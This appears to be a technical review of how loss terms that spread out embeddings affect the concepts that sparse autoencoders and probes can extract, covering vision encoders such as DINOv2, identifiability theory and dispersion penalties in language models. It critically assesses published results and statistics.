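Adding the contrastive loss to an SAE takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for frozen embeddings of images and text. Its SAE keeps 32 active entries per input, and the added loss pushes the sparse codes of different inputs apart. On text embeddings, this SAE beat the same SAE without the added loss on all nine datasets. For example, a retrieval score for financial questions rose from 49.2 to 57.5 (the full embedding scored 62.7), and accuracy at classifying banking queries rose from 88.1% to 91.0%. The SAE with the added loss also had fewer dead entries.

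Wen and colleagues cite the identifiability theorem in support, but their loss uses each code as its own positive partner. Without pairs of different inputs from the same class, the theorem gives no reason to expect entries that match shared concepts. They did measure a substantial benefit in how well the codes preserve useful distinctions.

### A symmetric loss and a symmetric distribution

A loss that ignores rotation makes individual coordinates unreadable, but directions are still readable. After the 45-degree turn, the direction (0.71, 0.71) still picks out the cats. An SAE can find it as easily as before, because rotating the dictionary along with the embeddings gives the same sparse codes and the same reconstruction error. In synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the true directions were unrelated to the coordinate axes, yet one SAE design found nearly all of them when features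 were equally frequent.

The problem is worse if rotation leaves the distribution of embeddings unchanged, as it does for an exactly uniform distribution on the sphere or an isotropic Gaussian. Any rotation of an SAE's dictionary then reconstructs the embeddings equally well on average, so two training runs would find the same directions only by accident. A linear probe would still work, because its labels supply the information that the distribution lacks.

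Outside information other than labels can also help. *DSReg* starts from an encoder that has recovered the hidden variables up to a rotation, then uses how the observations depend on those variables to choose the rotation. If one variable affects pixels A and B and another affects only pixel C, there are three dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects all three pixels, so there are six. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers the original variables, apart from their order and signs. The proof requires that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations and that their effects don't systematically cancel.

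### Sparse structure behind random projections

Real embeddings only approximate these targets, and a penalty such as SIGReg, which checks batches along random directions, can miss a lot of structure. Consider embeddings in 256 dimensions with exactly eight active coordinates, chosen at random, each equal to 5.66 or −5.66. The covariance matrix is the identity, and every embedding has length 16, like a typical Gaussian vector. Yet the distribution has 256 obvious axes, and each embedding combines only eight of them, which is the sparse structure SAEs are trained to find.

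A random projection mixes all the coordinates and hides this almost completely. At t = 2, the characteristic function of the projected values typically differs from that of a normal distribution by about 0.004, well below the sampling error of about 0.04 in a batch of 256. If each coordinate is instead active independently with the same probability of 1 in 32, the number of active coordinates varies, and so do the lengths. The difference then grows to about 0.03 and has the same sign on nearly every slice, so averaging over many slices can reveal it. The penalty thus responds mainly to the spread of lengths and can leave sparse directions in place, but it does not create them.

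*Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) builds the sparsity into the target instead. It puts a ReLU at the end of the network and compares the outputs with samples from a rectified distribution, such as a Gaussian with its negative values set to zero. Accuracy fell substantially when rectified features were matched to an ordinary Gaussian, and also when the network was trained towards a Gaussian and the ReLU was added afterwards. The ReLU probably does more to determine the axes than the comparison does, because the comparison uses random one-dimensional projections, which are hardly sensitive to the choice of axes.

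On ImageNet-100, a linear probe on the encoder reached 85.1% accuracy with a rectified Gaussian target and 84.8% with LeJEPA. With the rectified target, only 27% of the output coordinates were zero, rather than the intended half. When about 1% of coordinates were active, accuracy was 82.7%, close to non-negative contrastive learning (82.6%) and slightly below SimCLR (83.4%). So the small accuracy gain over SimCLR that Wang and colleagues found for non-negative contrastive learning doesn't appear in every setup. Kuang and colleagues report that their coordinates are more statistically independent than those of some rival methods, but this is weaker evidence than a test of whether the coordinates match concepts.

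### Even spread can preserve every factor

Evenly spread embeddings can still linearly encode all the information a researcher wants. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assume that hidden factors are spread uniformly over a sphere and that an unknown one-to-one function turns them into data. Given factors z, the probability density of a positive partner z̃ is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so nearby settings are the most likely partners.

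With unlimited negatives, minimising InfoNCE makes the model's distribution of positive partners match the true one. The dot products between embeddings must then equal those between the hidden factors, up to a constant scale. A map between spheres that preserves dot products is a rotation or reflection, so the encoder inverts the unknown function up to such a rotation or reflection.

In simulations with ten-dimensional hidden vectors, a linear regression on the embeddings explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors, compared with 67.0% for the raw observations. The figure stayed above 98% when Zimmermann and colleagues tried several other distributions for the factors and the positive pairs. It fell sharply when the distribution of the factors was more concentrated than that of the positive pairs, because positive pairs are then no more alike than random pairs.

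Recovering individual factors requires breaking the rotational symmetry. One option is to measure similarity with a distance that changes under rotation. For example, the sum of absolute differences between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 2 before a 45-degree rotation and 1.41 after it. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, for factors spread uniformly over a region such as a box, a loss using such a distance recovers each factor separately if the positive pairs are distributed according to the same distance. In a test of this, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 98.6%, compared with about 58% for ordinary squared distance with no restriction on the embedding space. When the embeddings were confined to a box, even squared distance gave 99.8%, because the corners of the box fix the axes.

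### When recovery fails

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves the corresponding result for Gaussian embeddings and explains why training doesn't favor an encoder that distorts the space. If a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views, a linear function of it does too, but a purely quadratic one has a correlation of 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the views agree less. Among hidden variables that are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by adding noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

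That result covers variables on straight lines. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to curved spaces, such as the sphere of directions from which a camera can view an object or the doughnut-shaped set of positions of a two-jointed arm. In these spaces the Gaussian is not the only distribution that works. The target should match the geometry of the hidden variables, so uniformity on a sphere is right for only some factors.

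The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that positive pairs can differ in every factor. Zaliaduonis and colleagues show that when some factors stay fixed, a distorted geometry can have a lower loss than the true one. They construct an encoder that shrinks the factors that vary between positives relative to the fixed ones, then scales the result back to length 1. Even a slight shrinkage brings positives closer together, but it hardly affects uniformity.

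The damage was large in their simulations with a three-dimensional sphere. When positives could differ in every factor, a linear regression explained at least 99% of the variance in the factors for all five generating functions. When one coordinate stayed fixed, the figure fell to between 5% and 25% for four of the functions and 72% for the fifth. Using negatives that share the fixed coordinate brought all five to between 60% and 65%. An encoder designed to invert the generating function reached at least 88%, but nobody knows that function for photographs.

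## What trained vision encoders show: DINOv2's concepts and comparisons across models

The recovery theorems assume perfect training and positive pairs of a known kind. Widely used encoders meet neither assumption, so researchers have to measure how repulsion affects the concepts these encoders learn. One of the most closely studied is DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from Meta whose training loss includes an explicit term that pushes image embeddings apart.

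### KoLeo and the nearest neighbour

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained the models on 142 million unlabelled images. A student network and a teacher network see different crops of an image and score them against 128,000 learned prototypes. The student learns to match the teacher's scores, and the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's. A second loss does the same for patches hidden from the student. The repulsion comes from a third term, KoLeo:

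loss = −(1/n) × sum of log dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance from embedding i to its nearest neighbour in a batch of n embeddings, all scaled to length 1.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) introduced KoLeo in *Spreading Vectors for Similarity Search*, a paper on searching large image collections. They wanted to compress vectors by rounding each to the nearest of a fixed set of points on a sphere. Points in empty regions are wasted, so they trained a network to spread the vectors evenly. The name refers to Kozachenko and Leonenko, whose entropy estimator uses only nearest-neighbour distances. Entropy on a sphere is highest for a uniform distribution. KoLeo alone preserved neighbours poorly, so they combined it with a loss that keeps similar items close.

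KoLeo pushes an embedding away from its nearest neighbour with a strength proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance between them, so the push is ten times as strong at 0.1 as at 1. In Wang and Isola's uniformity measure, a pair contributes exp(−td²), whose slope approaches zero as the two embeddings meet. KoLeo therefore acts most strongly on near-duplicates, which the uniformity measure hardly pushes apart.

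The drawback is that KoLeo measures only each point's distance to its nearest neighbour. Four points spaced 60 degrees apart along half a circle have a loss of 0, even though the other half is empty. Two pairs on opposite sides of the circle also have a loss of 0 if the points within each pair are 60 degrees apart. Four points in a square do slightly better, with a loss of −0.35.

Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicate photographs from the training data, so the closest pairs are mostly different images that the encoder embeds similarly. The successor model, *DINOv3* (2025), keeps KoLeo at a weight of 0.1 but computes it in groups of only 16 images. An image's nearest neighbour in such a small group is often not very similar to it, which makes the repulsion gentler and less selective.

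Oquab and colleagues also trained their best model with and without KoLeo:

| Test | Without KoLeo | With KoLeo |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs), linear probe | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| ADE-20k, labelling every pixel | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Oxford landmarks, finding images of the same place | 55.6 | 63.9 |

The large gain is in retrieval, which depends directly on distances between embeddings. A linear probe gains less because it can amplify small differences itself. In a separate experiment that added components one by one, KoLeo raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet by 2.3 points and linear-probe accuracy by 0.6.

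Pixel labelling may not benefit because the repulsion isn't applied directly to the patch vectors. A vision transformer produces a vector for each patch, plus a class token that summarises the image. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the public DINOv3 recipe for ImageNet, in which KoLeo acts on the class token. Spreading out the class tokens of different images doesn't keep the patch vectors within an image distinct. During long DINOv3 training runs, patch vectors became more similar to the class token and segmentation got worse, even with KoLeo in the loss. Meta added a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

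### A dictionary of 32,000 concepts

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on a mid-sized DINOv2 model with 768 dimensions. The SAE's dictionary has 32,000 directions, of which about eight are active per token, and it reproduces over 88% of the variance. Many directions have recognisable meanings. The most important directions for segmentation follow the outlines of objects. Classification relies partly on "Elsewhere" directions, which are active everywhere except on an object such as a rabbit, but become inactive when the rabbit is removed from the picture. A heat map of such a direction would wrongly suggest that the model recognises rabbits by their background.

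Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with random directions and with a Grassmannian frame, which minimizes the largest overlap between any two directions. With this many directions, the two baselines have almost the same average overlap, as the lower bound in the opening section implies. The learned dictionary had more pairs with large positive or negative cosines than either baseline, and its directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Training started from random directions and made them overlap more.

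Some of this overlap may come from the method. To make the SAE more stable, Fel and colleagues required every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations. If the activations have a large mean, these averages share it, which raises the cosines between them. The SAE's training objective also favors directions where the activations vary most, so an uneven dictionary may just reflect uneven activations.

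Other overlaps seem meaningful. The 100 directions most important for a task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen ones. Some pairs pointed in almost opposite directions and represented opposite concepts, such as white and black shirts. This SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs a separate direction for each end of an axis. A cosine near −1 can therefore indicate that two concepts are related. Directions that were often active together were only slightly more similar than others, with a correlation of 0.28.

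The codes were also not entirely sparse. Three entries were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. In the final layers, position occupied only about two dimensions. After Fel and colleagues removed position, patches from one image still formed a smooth, low-dimensional set. We wouldn't expect this if each patch were just a short list of unrelated active features.

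### Concepts as regions

To explain this smoothness, Fel and colleagues propose that a concept is a region around an archetype, or typical example, rather than a direction. A token might be the sum of a mixture of animal archetypes close to "rabbit", a mixture of colours close to "brown" and a mixture of textures close to "fluffy". They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, because the Minkowski sum of several sets is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each.

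The idea has a basis in the architecture, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, so its output lies within the region those vectors enclose. The layer then adds its heads' outputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) formally contrasts mixtures of points, which stay within a bounded region, with the sums of directions used by SAEs, which have non-negative weights and can extend without limit.

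The evidence is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. Mixtures of just ten archetypes reconstructed an image's tokens better than the SAE did, but the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex and so contains every straight line between its points. The finding is consistent with the hypothesis only if different tokens are mixtures of different groups of archetypes, or if real tokens fill the region very unevenly.

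If the hypothesis holds, steering would mean moving an activation towards an archetype and stopping there. Adding αv to an activation has no natural stopping point, and a large α can push it far from anything the model normally produces. But changing only a rabbit's colour from brown to white requires knowing which part of the activation represents colour, and Fel and colleagues prove that activations from one layer generally don't determine this. A regular hexagon, for example, can be written as the Minkowski sum of either two triangles or three line segments. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the right decomposition.

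These results don't show how KoLeo affects concepts. Fel and colleagues list it, along with the prototypes, among several influences that might favour mixtures of archetypes, but they didn't vary it. If DINOv2 applies KoLeo to the class token, as the DINOv3 recipe does, it acts directly on only one of the 261 tokens per image used to train the SAE. Oquab and colleagues trained one model with KoLeo and one without, but compared them only on the benchmarks in the table. Fitting the same SAE to both would show whether KoLeo changes the dictionary.

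Later work shows how much the dictionary depends on the extraction method, even when the encoder stays the same. An ordinary SAE treats every patch separately, so nothing encourages it to use the same entry for neighbouring patches of grass, according to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026). Their method splits each patch's code into a smooth part, which should resemble that of its neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects. It recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2, its entries matched whole objects and regions better, but it reconstructed fine detail less well. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) lets each concept occupy a block of several directions. On DINOv3, blocks of four gave concept maps about five times smoother than single directions, and some blocks tracked the direction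 of sunlight in rendered scenes.

### Spread and binding in 26 encoders

Comparing models can show whether well-spread embeddings correlate with better representations, but not whether the spread causes the improvement. Chung and Kim tested binding, here meaning the representation of which shape is in which position. For example, if the query shows a red circle to the left of a green square, the correct match shows a circle to the left of a square in two new colours, and the three wrong candidates have swapped or repeated shapes. The encoder's choice is the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the query.

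The participation ratio had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy, and isotropy, measured as the share of variance outside the largest eigenvalue, had a correlation of 0.11. The effective rank of the encoder's Jacobian had a correlation of 0.69. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each embedding coordinate changes as each pixel changes, and its singular values measure how strongly the embedding responds to different small changes in the image. Applying the participation-ratio formula to these singular values gives the effective rank, which is high if the encoder responds about equally to many of these changes. Chung and Kim estimated it from 32 random directions, so its maximum is 32.

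| Encoder | Training method | Participation ratio, share of dimensions | Jacobian rank | Binding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | Decorrelation | 0.11 | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| VICReg | Decorrelation | 0.06 | 28.8 | 43.6% |
| SwAV | Clustering | 0.08 | 29.9 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | Student and teacher | 0.22 | 24.2 | 30.2% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | Contrastive | 0.11 | 16.3 | 22.4% |
| MAE, ViT-B | Filling in hidden patches | 0.00 | 27.9 | 18.2% |
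| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Matching images and captions | 0.14 | 20.8 | 13.8% |

Barlow Twins and VICReg spread embeddings without repelling individual pairs. Barlow Twins correlates the embedding coordinates of two views of each image and pushes each coordinate's correlation with itself towards 1 and all other correlations towards 0. VICReg pulls the two views together and penalises both coordinates that vary too little and covariance between different coordinates. Both losses favour isotropy where they apply, yet the embeddings Chung and Kim measured had low participation ratios.

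Architecture is a serious confound in this ranking. The top three encoders are the only ResNet-50s, an older convolutional design, and most of the others are vision transformers. Chung and Kim controlled separately for embedding size and parameter count, but not for architecture. Recalculating the correlations for the other 23 encoders gives 0.46 for the Jacobian rank and 0.48 for the participation ratio. The apparent advantage of sensitivity over spread therefore depends on the three ResNet-50s.

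The accuracies are also low. Random guessing would score 25%, and only five of the 26 encoders did better. An encoder that recorded which shapes were present but ignored colour and position would have to guess among three of the four candidates, and would score about 33%. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg clearly exceeded 33%. Scores as low as 9% mean that something else, perhaps colour, systematically drew some encoders to the wrong candidates.

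A test on natural photographs avoids the architecture problem by comparing 13 versions of CLIP, all of them vision transformers. Across these models, the Jacobian rank correlated with accuracy at choosing the right caption over a slightly altered one (0.69). The rank remained a useful predictor after Chung and Kim controlled for model size and ImageNet accuracy. Sensitivity may well matter for such tasks, though 13 related models are a small sample.

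It is less clear that decorrelation causes the sensitivity. Chung and Kim argue that the Barlow Twins loss acts directly on the Jacobian, because each view differs from the original image by a small change, which the Jacobian maps to a change in the embedding. But if the changes to the two views are independent, their product averages to zero, so the correlations between the views reflect differences between images rather than the encoder's response to small changes.

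### Orthogonal concepts without evenly spread examples

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh seem to reach the opposite conclusion about geometry in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026). They ask what embeddings must look like for linear probes trained on some combinations of concepts, such as red circles and blue squares, to work on all the others.

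The theorem covers two-valued concepts and probes trained by gradient descent on a logistic loss, which eventually maximises the margin between classes. It assumes that probes trained on any sufficiently informative set of concept combinations classify every combination correctly and give identical probabilities. The embedding must then be a sum with one component per concept, and changing one concept must shift it in a direction perpendicular to the shift from changing any other.

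Suppose the training examples are a red circle at (0, 0), a red square at (1, 0) and a blue square at (1.8, 0.6). If the colour and shape components add, a blue circle is at (0.8, 0.6). The shape probe with the widest margin puts its boundary halfway between the red circle and the red square, at 0.5 on the first coordinate, so it misclassifies the blue circle as a square. The colour shift, (0.8, 0.6), has a cosine of 0.8 with the shape shift. If the colour shift were (0, 1), the blue circle would be at (0, 1) and the probe would classify it correctly.

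Exact orthogonality is necessary only if the probabilities must be identical. With a colour shift of (0.3, 0.95), the blue circle is closer to the boundary but still on the correct side, so "requires" in the title is too strong if the goal is only accurate classification.

The embeddings of trained vision encoders can be partly described as sums of one component per concept. Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on images with known combinations of factors such as shape, size and colour. Such sums explained 40–60% of the variance in the directions that probes used, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between shifts for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models whose embeddings were closer to such sums also classified unseen combinations more accurately.

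These results are compatible with Chung and Kim's because the spread of examples and the angles between concepts can vary independently. The earlier example of cats and dogs at the corners of a square showed that swapping the positions of inputs can make a linear probe fail without changing the spread. The spread can also change while the concepts stay perpendicular. If shape and colour vary along perpendicular axes, each with variance 1, reducing the colour variance to 0.01 lowers the participation ratio from 2 to 1.02. Uselis and colleagues rescale the variances to be equal before measuring how well the sums fit, which deliberately removes the differences that a participation ratio measures.

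The two tests also use the embeddings differently. A trained probe can amplify a concept that has little variance, while the raw cosine in Chung and Kim's test depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. An encoder could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

Binding also depends on what counts as a concept. If an embedding is the sum of components for "circle", "square", "left" and "right", it is the same whichever shape is on the left, even if the components are perfectly orthogonal. If the concepts are instead "shape on the left" and "shape on the right", a sum of orthogonal components represents the arrangement unambiguously. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of concepts don't capture how attributes bind to objects or how objects relate in space.

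Their comparison also gives little evidence that orthogonal concepts depend on training that pushes examples apart. CLIP repels mismatched images and captions, while the original DINO has no term that repels pairs, yet sums of components explained similar shares of the variance across the models. The models also differ in data, size and architecture, so isolating the effect of repulsion would require training otherwise identical encoders with and without it.

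## Spreading out the hidden states of language models

Several groups have trained the same language model with and without a term that spreads out its representations, a comparison that the vision studies lack. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer, called the token's hidden state. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of the final hidden state with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with larger dot products get higher probabilities. Papers on crowding often conflate hidden states, which depend on the input, with output vectors, which are weights.

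### Why the vectors crowd into a cone

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the hidden states of three early language models pointed in similar directions, as if they all lay in a narrow cone. The cone generally narrowed with depth, and in GPT-2's last layer the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of different words was close to 1.

One explanation is based on word frequency. Training raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the scores of all the others. A rare token seldom comes next, so training pushes its output vector away from most hidden states. Rare tokens therefore end up close together whatever they mean, as *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) explains.

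Another explanation is that the optimiser shifts the output vectors. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reviews evidence that these vectors are spread almost isotropically around their own centre, but that the centre has moved away from the origin. For any one prediction, the gradients for all the output vectors sum to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave their average unchanged. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by the typical size of past gradients. That size differs between tokens, so the scaled gradients no longer sum to zero and the average drifts.

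Attention also crowds hidden states together, because it adds to each token's vector a weighted average computed from other tokens. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the tokens of an idealised transformer converge to a single point as the number of layers grows. It also reports that in OLMo 3 7B, similarity rose with depth most clearly before training, and that training gradually reversed this. Attention can't be the only cause of crowding, because *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers.

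*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how token vectors move during training. In two families of GPT-style models, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than those of rare tokens. A curved surface is nearly flat over such a small region, so Bernas and colleagues argue that training strengthens a few flat directions at the expense of the rest. In support of this, directions fitted to the activations captured more of the training gradient than control directions did. The link with frequency was weak or absent in EuroBERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words.

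Ordinary training settings can also affect how spread out a model's vectors are. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters. Larger batches and stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights, raised the effective rank of the output vectors, often without improving predictions. The rank of the final hidden states varied much less and didn't follow that of the output vectors.

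A shift shared by all hidden states is mostly harmless for concept extraction. A linear probe can account for it with its intercept and an SAE with its constant term, and it cancels out when a steering vector is computed as the difference between two means. The shift does distort cosine similarities between raw states, but subtracting the mean corrects this. Normalising the states to length 1, as some transformers do throughout, would still leave them in a cone. A few directions with very large variance are a worse problem, because they dominate an SAE's reconstruction error.

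### The dispersion loss

Liu and colleagues add a term to the prediction loss that repels the hidden states of different tokens in the same passage:

loss = log [ sum of exp(−θᵢⱼ/(πτ)) over all pairs i ≠ j ]

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle in radians between two hidden states, so θᵢⱼ/π runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. The term is applied at every layer, with a temperature τ of 1 and a weight of 0.1.

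At this temperature, the term pushes a coincident pair apart only 1.65 times as hard as a perpendicular one, much like a contrastive loss at high temperature. Averaging over pairs instead of summing changes the loss only by a constant. The averaged loss is 0 when all states coincide, −0.14 when every pair has a cosine of 0.9, −0.38 for two tight clusters at opposite poles, and −0.50 when every pair is perpendicular. Most of the drop in loss therefore comes from leaving the cone rather than breaking up clusters.

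Liu and colleagues measure crowding by computing the mean cosine at each layer and its rank correlation with depth. The correlation was higher in smaller models, both across the GPT-2, Qwen and Bloom families and among four GPT-2-like models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward layers. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the change, so a steady rise from 0.10 to 0.12 scores the same as one from 0.10 to 0.99. The mean cosine in the last few layers showed the same trend less clearly.

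They then trained four existing models on another 200 million tokens from Wikipedia. With the ordinary loss, the cosines in GPT-2's deeper layers stayed close to 1, but the dispersion loss spread them out considerably. The table gives average scores on ten language benchmarks, over three runs for each trained version.

| Model | Before extra training | Ordinary loss | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
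| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The gains over the ordinary loss are small but consistent. Some of the benefit may come from regularisation in general. Periodically resetting the token embeddings, which is not designed to change the geometry, also beat the ordinary loss on GPT-2 (35.36) and Qwen3-0.6B (46.79), though it did worse on the other two models.

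The evidence from full pre-training is weaker. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, and the dispersion loss raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 34.84 to 36.01. Six benchmarks improved and four got worse. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 7.4 points, while the other nine rose by about 0.5 on average. Eight of the ten scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be if each test had 200 questions. With that many questions, a typical score would have a sampling error of about three points.

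Liu and colleagues tested no probes, SAEs or steering vectors, so the benchmarks are the only evidence that the extra spread is useful.

### Lower cosines without more dimensions

Hidden states can have a lower average cosine without using more dimensions. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, trained nine models further on text in ten African languages, with a separate penalty for each property. The first applied to the mean cosine between final-layer states, and the second to a low IsoScore, which depends only on the covariance matrix.

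In Qwen3 8B, the cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.69 and left the IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places. In Gemma 3 1B, it lowered the average cosine by 0.22 and the IsoScore slightly. The isotropy penalty raised Gemma's IsoScore by 0.029 and hardly affected the cosine. The cosine penalty may mostly have moved the centre of the states towards the origin, which leaves the covariance unchanged. The dispersion loss may also work largely this way.

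Neither penalty improved average benchmark scores much. Compared with ordinary further training, the cosine penalty changed the average by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, and the isotropy penalty changed it by between −0.2 and +0.1 points.

The effect of a repulsion penalty also depends on which vectors it spreads out. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (2026) added a dispersion term to a Romanian–English translation model. Spreading the token embeddings, which are weights, raised the test-set BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 31.8 to 32.3. Spreading the hidden states raised it only to 31.9 and lowered the score on a second quality measure.

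### GeoLAN's two penalties

In *GeoLAN*, Pan and Woodard (2026) try to make language models easier to interpret by spreading out their hidden states. They draw on the Kakeya problem, a geometry question about how much lines or thin tubes pointing in many directions can overlap. They treat a token's path through the layers as a tube. Their main theorem states that if a model's tubes don't bunch together, its representation space divides into nearly perpendicular regions, called grains, and a linear probe can read each grain with little interference.

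The proof assumes that the overlap between any two grains is at most 1/K; it doesn't derive the readable grains from the spread of the states. In the ideal case, where K = 1, this condition rules out nothing because the overlap can never exceed 1.

The training penalty is easier to assess. It scales each hidden state to length 1, projects the states onto random unit vectors u and computes

penalty = mean over u of (variance of the projections − 1/d)²

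An isotropic set of unit vectors with mean zero has variance 1/d in every direction, so its penalty is zero. If all the states coincide, the variance is zero and the penalty is 1/d². The penalty is largest, about 2/d², when the states split evenly between two opposite points.

The penalty is tiny compared with the ordinary prediction loss, which is of order 1. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the penalty is at most about 0.00000012 per layer, and Pan and Woodard then multiply it by a weight of 0.001.

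GeoLAN combines this penalty with a second one on attention heads, the units that determine how much each token draws on the others. For each head, the second penalty computes the entropy of the singular values of the attention weight matrix and penalises its squared distance from a target. Low entropy means that the head's attention follows only a few patterns. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so if each were one unit below its target, this term would add about 10 to the loss at its weight of 0.01. If the training code matches the published formulas, nearly all of GeoLAN's effect must come from the attention penalty, although no run used either penalty alone.

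### What changed in the GeoLAN models

Pan and Woodard fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and three sizes of Gemma 3 on 10 billion tokens, with four random seeds for each setting. The baseline has no penalties and no weight decay, and the control has weight decay of 0.1. GeoLAN also has no weight decay, so the baseline is the cleaner comparison. In the table, cone concentration is the share of the final layer's variance in the ten largest eigenvalues.

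| Measure | Baseline | Control | GeoLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone concentration, Llama-3-8B | 32.53% | 32.71% | 32.37% |
| Cone concentration, Gemma-3-1B | 84.55% | 84.53% | 85.34% |
| Probe efficiency (PCA), Llama-3-8B | 504.0 | 503.8 | 504.2 |
| Grain purity, Llama-3-8B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Grain stability across seeds, Llama-3-8B | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| Paraphrase stability, Llama-3-8B | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.256 |

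The paper presents these differences mainly as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation across runs. Compared with the control, d is −1.33 for Llama's cone concentration, +0.97 for its probe efficiency and +1.35 for Gemma-3-1B's cone concentration. By convention, a magnitude above 0.8 is large. But runs that start from the same pretrained model barely differ, so their standard deviation is small and a change of a third of a percentage point counts as large.

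The text also gives p = 0.027 for Llama's −1.33, but that p-value comes from comparing cone concentration averaged over all layers with the baseline, where d is −1.24. Compared with the control, p is 0.22 for the average over layers and 0.09 for the final layer. The geometry results cover about 60 comparisons, of which about three would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

The tests found little evidence that interpretability improved. Probe efficiency is meant to measure how few components a linear method needs to recover meaningful variation, but it lies between 500 and 505 for every model and setting. An increase of 0.4 doesn't show that concepts became easier to read. Grain stability, the similarity of the principal components across seeds, fell slightly in Llama. Paraphrase stability, which measures whether rewording a sentence activates the same grains, fell in the two smaller Gemma models.

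Pan and Woodard also swapped activations between clean and corrupted prompts for 2,000 exam questions. GeoLAN left the models' accuracy on corrupted prompts about the same. On sentence pairs that test for social stereotypes, Gemma-3-12B with GeoLAN preferred the stereotype in 66.75% of cases, down from 67.4% for the baseline (p = 0.0065). The difference from the control was not significant (p = 0.24). Pan and Woodard did not test SAEs or steering.

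### Isotropy permits clusters

Making hidden states fully isotropic might not be desirable, even if a penalty could do it. Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy is incompatible with clusters and therefore with linear classification.

Mickus and Attieh argue that isotropy conflicts with clustering, which they measure with the silhouette score. This score is high when points are close to others with the same label and far from the rest. IsoScore, a measure of isotropy, is highest when the variances along all the principal axes are equal. The variance along an axis is half the mean squared difference between pairs of points on that axis, so they infer that maximising isotropy means increasing the distance between every pair of points, including pairs in the same cluster. They conclude that isotropy also conflicts with linear classification, because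 a linear classifier does best when each class shrinks to a point.

Their experiments seem to confirm this. When they optimised sentence and word embeddings directly for four classification tasks, the silhouette score rose as IsoScore fell, with correlations from −0.81 to −0.98.

But a simple arrangement is both perfectly isotropic and perfectly clustered. It has one tight cluster at +1 and another at −1 on each of the d coordinate axes, and all 2d clusters are the same size. The mean is zero. Each coordinate is ±1 for 1/d of the points and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 1/d. No point has two nonzero coordinates, so the covariances are zero and the covariance matrix is exactly I/d, where I is the identity matrix. The four points on a circle from the opening section are the case d = 2. A linear classifier can separate all the classes by using each cluster's centre as the weight vector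 for its class, since a point's dot product is 1 with its own centre and 0 or −1 with the others.

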